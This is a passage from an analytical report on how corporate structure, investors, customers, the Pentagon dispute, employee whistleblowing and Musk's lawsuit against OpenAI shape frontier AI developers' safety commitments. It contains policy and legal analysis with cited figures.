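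| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose this voting power once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

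Ordinary investors therefore can't overrule the Trust, but the founders may be able to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust by voting together. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders leave. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and his staff prevailed over the board by threatening to leave, not through a vote.

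That might be a sensible protection against foolish trustees, who answer to nobody outside the Trust. But it also means the Trust is weakest in the situation where people most need it, when the founders and staff all want to launch something dangerous and stand to become much richer if they do.

Large investors also have influence without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%. Google has no say in who sits on Anthropic's board, but when somebody proposes delaying a product, the directors will know that missing a target could cost the company some of that funding.

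### What the Trust can find out

Trustees who meet only occasionally depend on the company for information, as OpenAI's board did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to order a public or private outside review of all or part of a Risk Report (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The policy also requires the company to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

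The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The trustees can declare that the public version leaves out too much. If the report covers a model above Anthropic's "highly capable" threshold, that declaration makes an outside review compulsory.

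These powers are useful, probably more so from day to day than the power to elect directors. Their main weakness is that Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for the reviewers before the board and the Trust decide, though it says it will work towards this. The trustees also can't veto a change to the policy itself, because the board only has to consult them.

It also matters whether the trustees would know what to ask. Lichtenberg lists four, with one seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, did, but he left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But a former central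 banker knows something about resisting market pressure, and the trustees can now hire the technical expertise they lack.

### Do developers copy one another's structures?

AI developers have copied the benefit corporation label. Anthropic became a benefit corporation in 2021, followed by the start-up Inflection AI in 2022, xAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025. In May 2025 OpenAI justified its choice by describing the benefit corporation as the standard for-profit structure for other leading AI developers, naming Anthropic and xAI. This is unusually direct evidence that precedent influenced a developer's choice, because OpenAI cited its rivals' decisions to explain its own. Its description was out of date, however, because xAI had dropped the status a year earlier.

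OpenAI had other reasons to become a benefit corporation. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and a benefit corporation could issue them while still presenting itself as a company with a mission. The attorneys general would probably have resisted a switch to a conventional company even more strongly.

None of the other largest developers has copied Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar role, but it is left over from OpenAI's earlier structure, and OpenAI tried to remove its control in 2024. The Trust probably has not spread because giving people with no financial stake a majority of the board takes far more power from founders and investors than a duty to balance interests does, since hardly anyone can enforce that duty.

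Anthropic's most recent structural change, extra votes for its founders, borrowed a practice from outside AI and made the company more like its competitors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Founders of other technology companies often have them, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

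### Does the structure change what a company does?

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI an F, which is roughly the order of how much their structures limit investors. These grades are only limited evidence that structure makes a difference, because structure is itself one of the four indicators behind the grade, and a company with an unusual structure gets marks for having it whether or not it has any effect. The other three indicators are about whistleblowing.

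Conduct is a better test, and the companies differ less in conduct than in corporate form. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute also found that all four had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a charity above it, Google DeepMind is a unit of a much larger company, and Meta has a founder who controls most of the votes. Their similar conduct despite these differences suggests that competition and government demand affected them more than their charters did.

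The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, which lost it a contract. Its directors could defend that decision by citing their duty to balance interests, without having to show that it would pay off. But the directors of an ordinary company could probably have defended it too, by citing staff morale and reputation. Google, which had no public benefit in its charter, decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. Anthropic's refusal also had limits. When asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude.

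Anthropic's leaders held strong views about safety before they created the Trust, so it is hard to separate the structure's effect from theirs. Clearer evidence would be a case where the Trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopped something management wanted to do, but no such case seems to be public. Management might have held back some plans because it expected a refusal, but outsiders would not hear about those.

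### Room to refuse, or a slow retreat

Defenders of the benefit corporation think its main value is that it lets directors turn down money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Gadinis thinks refusing his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect people other than stockholders.

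This is an advantage for a developer with many small stockholders. If a buyer offered 50% above the market price and planned to close the safety team, the board would have a legal reason to refuse. But the law would equally protect a board that accepted, provided it had considered the offer first. At Anthropic, being a benefit corporation adds less protection than it seems to, because the founders' 50.1% could block most takeovers anyway.

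Before the share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit-corporation status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Some may have, but the sale was still the largest on record, even though the buyers got almost no power over the company. For now, other developers can't easily claim that investors would refuse to fund a company that limits investors' power.

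Critics reply that investors get their way in the end, and OpenAI is their best example. Each time it needed more capital, it loosened the limits on what investors could earn, from nothing in 2015 to up to 100 times their money in 2019 and any amount since 2025. Under the terms of SoftBank's 2025 investment, a $40 billion funding round could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

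The nonprofit does better with its 26% stake than it would have under the profit caps if OpenAI is merely very successful, but far worse if AI produces the kind of wealth that OpenAI designed the caps for. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps on all investors and staff had added up to $1 trillion, and ignore any later dilution or extra shares. If OpenAI eventually paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would get $208 billion with its stake and nothing under the caps. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion with its stake and $4 trillion under the caps. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount if the total payout is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit can receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of what it loses at very high payouts.

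Some companies move in the opposite direction. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a benefit corporation in 2021. But Veeva wasn't trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing, and its mission didn't require it to consider withholding its best product. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

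OpenAI would also have retreated further if the decision had been its own. Its directors were ready to give up the nonprofit's control in 2024, but they changed the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general, whom neither OpenAI nor its investors had chosen. The attorneys general could act because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same power over it. If its founders and trustees agreed to put growth first, the only person who could object in court might be a stockholder with $2 million of shares and a weak case.

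## Pressure from customers, investors and staff

Few people who deal with a frontier developer can sue its directors, but customers, investors and staff can all penalize the company for its decisions.

### What a month's delay costs

Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, it had to publish figures that let outsiders estimate what caution would cost it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter, but spent $17.5 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million.

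If every customer stopped paying for a month, Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion. Holding back a new model does less damage because customers keep paying for the existing ones, so the company mainly loses growth. Suppose revenue would otherwise grow by 47% in the next quarter, as it did in the last, or about 13.7% a month. Suppose a delay stops that growth for one month, while costs stay the same because Anthropic has already committed to buying the computing power. The company would then take in about $22 billion in the next quarter instead of $25 billion. The $3 billion difference is more than five times the third quarter's operating loss.

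That is probably too high. Growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, and if it slowed again to 20%, the same delay would cost about $1.2 billion. If only half the growth depended on the new model, the cost at the faster rate would be about $1.5 billion. But these figures assume that no customer leaves for good. If customers who bring in 5% of revenue moved permanently to a competitor during the delay, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

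Anthropic could afford any of this. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover a $3 billion shortfall nearly fifty times, and it raised another $81.3 billion in November. A month of caution wouldn't threaten its survival, so a developer in this position can't honestly say it has no choice.

The computing contracts are a bigger source of pressure. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within twelve months at $70 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated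 payments that the $895 billion does not include. Anthropic can pay these bills only if it grows several times larger or keeps raising money. Management therefore accepted much of the pressure on future release dates when it signed the contracts, before anyone had tested the models.

Under the same contracts, delaying a model can cost little at one time and a lot at another. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that the company can't sell services it lacks the computers to run. While capacity is short, a new model can't bring in many extra customers, so postponing it loses little revenue. Once large data centres open, the company pays for idle machines every week it lacks a new model to fill them.

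Investors also impose deadlines, such as the revenue targets attached to $30 billion of Google's funding for Anthropic. A share sale creates another deadline, because bad news just before it reduces how much the company can raise. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, after the sale, when a fall in the share price could no longer reduce the amount raised. The timing may be a coincidence, and Anthropic would have risked lawsuits by hiding a planned delay from buyers.

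Listing also brings some accountability. In its commentary on the share sale, The State of AI argues that talking about catastrophic risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and even helped its brand. But a company is legally liable for how it describes its risks in a prospectus. Investors can sue if it misleads them, though only over the value of their shares, not over anyone's safety.

### How deadlines have shortened testing

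The best evidence that launch dates shorten safety testing comes from OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to launch in May, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

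In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Most of the critics in both stories were anonymous. A week of automated tests could also cover more than a month of manual ones. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it took people two months to notice some of GPT-4's dangers.

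Companies are more willing to spend money on testing than to delay a release for it, because delay is so expensive. By the earlier calculation, a month's delay might cost Anthropic $3 billion, enough to employ 3,000 more testers for a year at $1 million each. Companies seeking profit therefore have reason to prefer safety work they can do during development over work that must happen between finishing a model and releasing it.

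The threat of government intervention can give a company a commercial reason to delay a model it isn't sure about. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. He meant this as a criticism, since he thought reactive regulation would discourage research.

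### What business customers reward

Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, and Axios credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Those businesses may be paying for safety, but many of them buy Claude because it is very good at writing code.

Surveys offer some support. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked 600 American technology buyers in 2024 why they had switched models, and 46% cited security and safety, slightly more than cited price or performance. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and buyers who chose "security and safety" were probably thinking of leaked customer data rather than engineered viruses. Menlo's survey the following year found that performance mattered most and that only 11% of buyers had changed supplier in the past year.

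Customers also care about price. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer that has to cut prices to compete can't easily charge extra for a safeguard that mainly protects people other than its customers.

Business demand for safety is real but narrow, and it gives a developer little reason to refuse a customer whose plans would endanger other people. In 2026 the American military, as a customer, asked for fewer limits.

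### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a person deciding that it should.

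In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with surveillance. For example, an agency might lawfully buy separate records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

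On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

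Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first applied to an American company.

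Losing the contract itself cost Anthropic at most $25 million a quarter, or about half a percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars that year. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

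None of these customers needed to believe that Claude had become less safe. They were afraid of what the government might do to them.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. This doesn't prove that refusing had no financial cost, because a judge in California blocked the measures on 26 March, before they had taken full effect. Some consumers also rewarded the company. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within about a day of Trump's order, although individual subscriptions are worth far less to Anthropic than business contracts.

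### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but still able to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported at the time.

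The final rulings came a month apart. The table's right-hand column relies on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | A broader supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
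| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't change or switch off a model the military has deployed | It shapes the behaviour of every new version through training |
| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public, which made the penalty unlawful retaliation | Because Anthropic refused a contract term, so its free speech wasn't at issue |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalty | Responding afterwards was enough |
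| Result | Designation set aside and wider ban ruled illegal | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two courts applied different laws. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the Californian court's conclusions under the narrower definition, so Anthropic could be a risk under one law and not under the other. But the courts contradict each other about why the government acted.

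The Californian court seems to have the stronger argument on that question. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government later worked with the company on its Mythos model. These actions don't fit well with a genuine fear of sabotage, but they are consistent with wanting to punish a critic as a warning to others.

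The Pentagon did have a practical concern. The same official, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

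This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which the Californian court agreed it was free to do. Amodei had offered to help with the change. But the argument does little to justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its payroll department.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat itself. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants to keep a limit the military dislikes will have to consider the possible penalty as well as the lost sale.

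On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed several earlier rulings in favour of the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

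### What the other developers agreed to

By the time of the ultimatum, the leading developers had already abandoned their general bans on military work.

| Developer | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Anthropic | No exceptions for government users | June 2024: let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
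| Meta | No military use of Llama | November 2024: exempted American national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | A 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: deleted the pledge |

The order of events suggests that each change made the next one easier. When Google dropped its pledge, three of its main competitors had already relaxed theirs, and Google justified the decision partly by pointing to global competition over AI. But the American military was a potential customer for all four companies, which could also explain the changes. Meta had another reason. Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, and after that Meta could hardly keep refusing the model to the American military.

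Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had accepted "all lawful use" in classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order.

OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. But the extracts it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI relied on additional safeguards, such as running the model on its own cloud systems and involving cleared staff. In a memo that soon leaked, Amodei told his employees that these safeguards were "safety theater".

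After days of criticism from users and its own staff, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and that it had looked opportunistic.

Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Information, the contract states that the AI isn't intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto a lawful military decision.

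Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have changed what its rivals' contracts cover, but not who decides which uses are allowed. OpenAI probably wouldn't have revised its surveillance clause within days if Anthropic hadn't just given up a contract over the same subject. But all three rivals accepted the Pentagon's main demand, that suppliers not forbid any lawful use.

In the two-company game, a penalty for dropping a safeguard can keep both companies careful. In this case, the government penalized the company that kept its safeguard and gave contracts to more flexible companies. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, which is more effective when the customer applying it can also label a company a threat to national security.

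### Staff who object

Employees were the most persistent critics of Anthropic's rivals. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and in March some filed a brief in the Washington case in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's agreement. In April more than 600 Google employees reportedly asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but the company went ahead.

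Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the drone contract that the company then decided not to renew. The circumstances differed as well as the number of signatures. In 2018 Google was giving up one modest contract, but by 2026 its rivals were already working with the Pentagon and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

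Staff can only act as a check if they can speak publicly, and OpenAI had made that very expensive for people who left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

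Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Years of private discomfort inside the company had not changed the policy, but within a week of its exposure outside the company, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing most of them from the agreements and would not cancel their equity.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They asked companies to accept four principles:

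- No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Support for open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected.
- No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories wasn't illegal.

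### Whether exposure at one company changed the others

The best evidence that it did comes from Anthropic. A few weeks after the letter, a former employee revealed on LessWrong that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. One of its founders replied that the company had stopped using them, that it regretted some unclear wording, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say they had and to raise safety concerns. People were asking about Anthropic's agreements because of what had happened at OpenAI.

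By October 2024 Anthropic's safety policy limited the use of non-disparagement agreements. In the current version, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If an agreement does contain a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't cover safety concerns, and the person may disclose that it exists.

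The policy also lets staff report possible violations anonymously to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board gets an update every quarter, and Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

This comes close to the letter's first two principles, though it offers no route to a regulator or an independent expert body. It also covers only violations of the safety policy. Since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, an employee who thinks the company should stop training a model has less to report, because continuing may no longer break any rule.

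OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only large developer to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and that it had done so only after the scandal. Press exposure therefore changed OpenAI and one close competitor that faced the same questions. The other developers made few visible changes until California's law gave them a legal reason to act.

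### What shares do to the incentive to speak

An employee with $4 million in vested shares and $2 million that she will earn only if she stays has financial reasons to keep quiet. If she publishes a warning and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $200,000 on her vested shares. If she loses her job, she also loses the $2 million. Under OpenAI's old agreement, she could have lost all $6 million by refusing to promise silence. Removing the agreement ended that penalty, but she could still lose the $2 million, which is more than most people would give up to publish a warning.

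Whether an employee can sell her shares also affects how freely she can speak. Shares in a private company are worth little to her until the company arranges a sale, and OpenAI's documents had let it exclude former staff from those sales. In June 2024, after further press reports, OpenAI promised to end this unequal treatment. Staff at a listed company can sell on the open market once any initial restrictions expire, so Anthropic's November listing should eventually make its employees harder to silence, though they may be less willing to speak in the months before they can sell.

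Some staff leave early anyway. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned the same year, and told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect from competition. A new employee has usually earned few shares, so leaving costs them less than it would cost a colleague of five years, who knows far more.

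Even employees who don't want the money for themselves have a reason to protect the share price. Anthropic matches some of its employees' charitable donations, a programme that accounted for $2 billion of its third-quarter costs. An engineer who has pledged most of her shares to malaria prevention would have to consider that a public warning could lower the share price and leave less money for bed nets.

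## Lawsuits over a company's mission and promises

Customers, investors and staff can penalize a company for breaking a promise, but a court can order the company to keep it or pay compensation. American law provides at least five ways to get such an order.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | State attorneys general, trustees and, in some states, donors | Someone gave property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient used it for something else | Return of the assets to that purpose, removal of the people in charge |
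| Contract | The other party to the agreement | A promise made in exchange for something, a breach and usually a loss | Damages, occasionally performance of the promise |
| Federal law on deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | An end to the practice, with fines mostly for breaking an earlier order |
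| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | An end to the practice and repayment, but no damages |
| Securities disclosure | Investors who traded the shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, plus intent or recklessness unless it was in a share-offering document | Damages for investors' losses, fines |

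Most safety pledges fall outside all five. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, no donor had given it money on the condition that it pause, and customers' contracts normally cover the service they buy, not a policy on the company's website. The FTC would have had to show that the pledge affected people's choice of chatbot. Investors would have had to show that the pledge misled them and caused them to lose money, which would have been hard while the company's value was rising.

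A promise can also be fraudulent if the person making it never intended to keep it. Changing one's mind later isn't fraud, so a case may depend on what people wrote privately when they made the promise.

### What OpenAI told Musk

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt to hold a frontier developer to its founding mission. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter until 2017 and $12.7 million for office space.

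In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to worry that donations wouldn't pay for the computing they needed. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar reassurance.

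In private notes from November, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying for its offices. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Altman had sent Musk an outline of the terms and later a draft of the announcement, and Musk replied to neither. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how much OpenAI was moving or how high the cap on investors' profits was.

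### The claims and the trial

Musk, who by then owned a competitor, xAI, sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that he had given money to OpenAI on condition that it remain a nonprofit and open source, and that this created a charitable trust, which OpenAI then broke. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly obtaining and keeping a benefit at his expense). He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI break its duties.

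Elon Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also asked for Sam Altman's removal from the board.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, because whether a trust existed was still a "toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). OpenAI then moved to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue and that there was no charitable trust to enforce (OpenAI, 2025).

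The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. She ruled that under California law a donor can sue to enforce the terms of a charitable gift, even one sent through an intermediary. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is made for a specific purpose, rather than for the charity's general purposes. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, so that question had to go to trial.

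The trial lasted three weeks, and the witnesses included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Musk told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity", as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had been unconditional. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused.

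The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust, so his claim was late if he had discovered the breach, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps.

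On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge had already begun a separate hearing on remedies. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict. The expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, roughly 3,500 times what Musk gave.

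Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

### What the verdict left open

The jury stopped at the first question on its form, so the verdict didn't decide:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust
- whether OpenAI broke its terms by building a for-profit business
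- whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped
- what a court should do about a charity that has moved its most valuable assets into a company.

The judge had also put several other claims into a second phase, including Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There seems to be no public report that he has filed one. The second phase might explain this, because a party usually can't appeal until the court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment. The appeal would be difficult anyway, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known about the breach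 is a question of fact.

The case is therefore a weak legal precedent. No other court has to follow the verdict, and it doesn't address how far a charity may commercialise its work. The January ruling that donors can sue may be more useful to future plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind other courts either.

The practical precedent is stronger, because OpenAI's conversion stood despite an almost two-year court challenge by the richest man in the world. Other founders may conclude that they can convert their own organizations if they move gradually and keep their donors informed. A donor who sues at the first small change may hear that nothing has gone wrong yet, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue.

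Time limits on lawsuits have a purpose, though. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict showed that Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. By 2024, employees and investors had spent five years building and funding the for-profit company, and undoing it would have hurt many people who had made no promises to Musk.

The case also made executives' private remarks public. In 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably never have seen that email or Brockman's notes. The trial made OpenAI's leaders explain themselves under oath but imposed no penalty, so it provided only part of what accountability requires.

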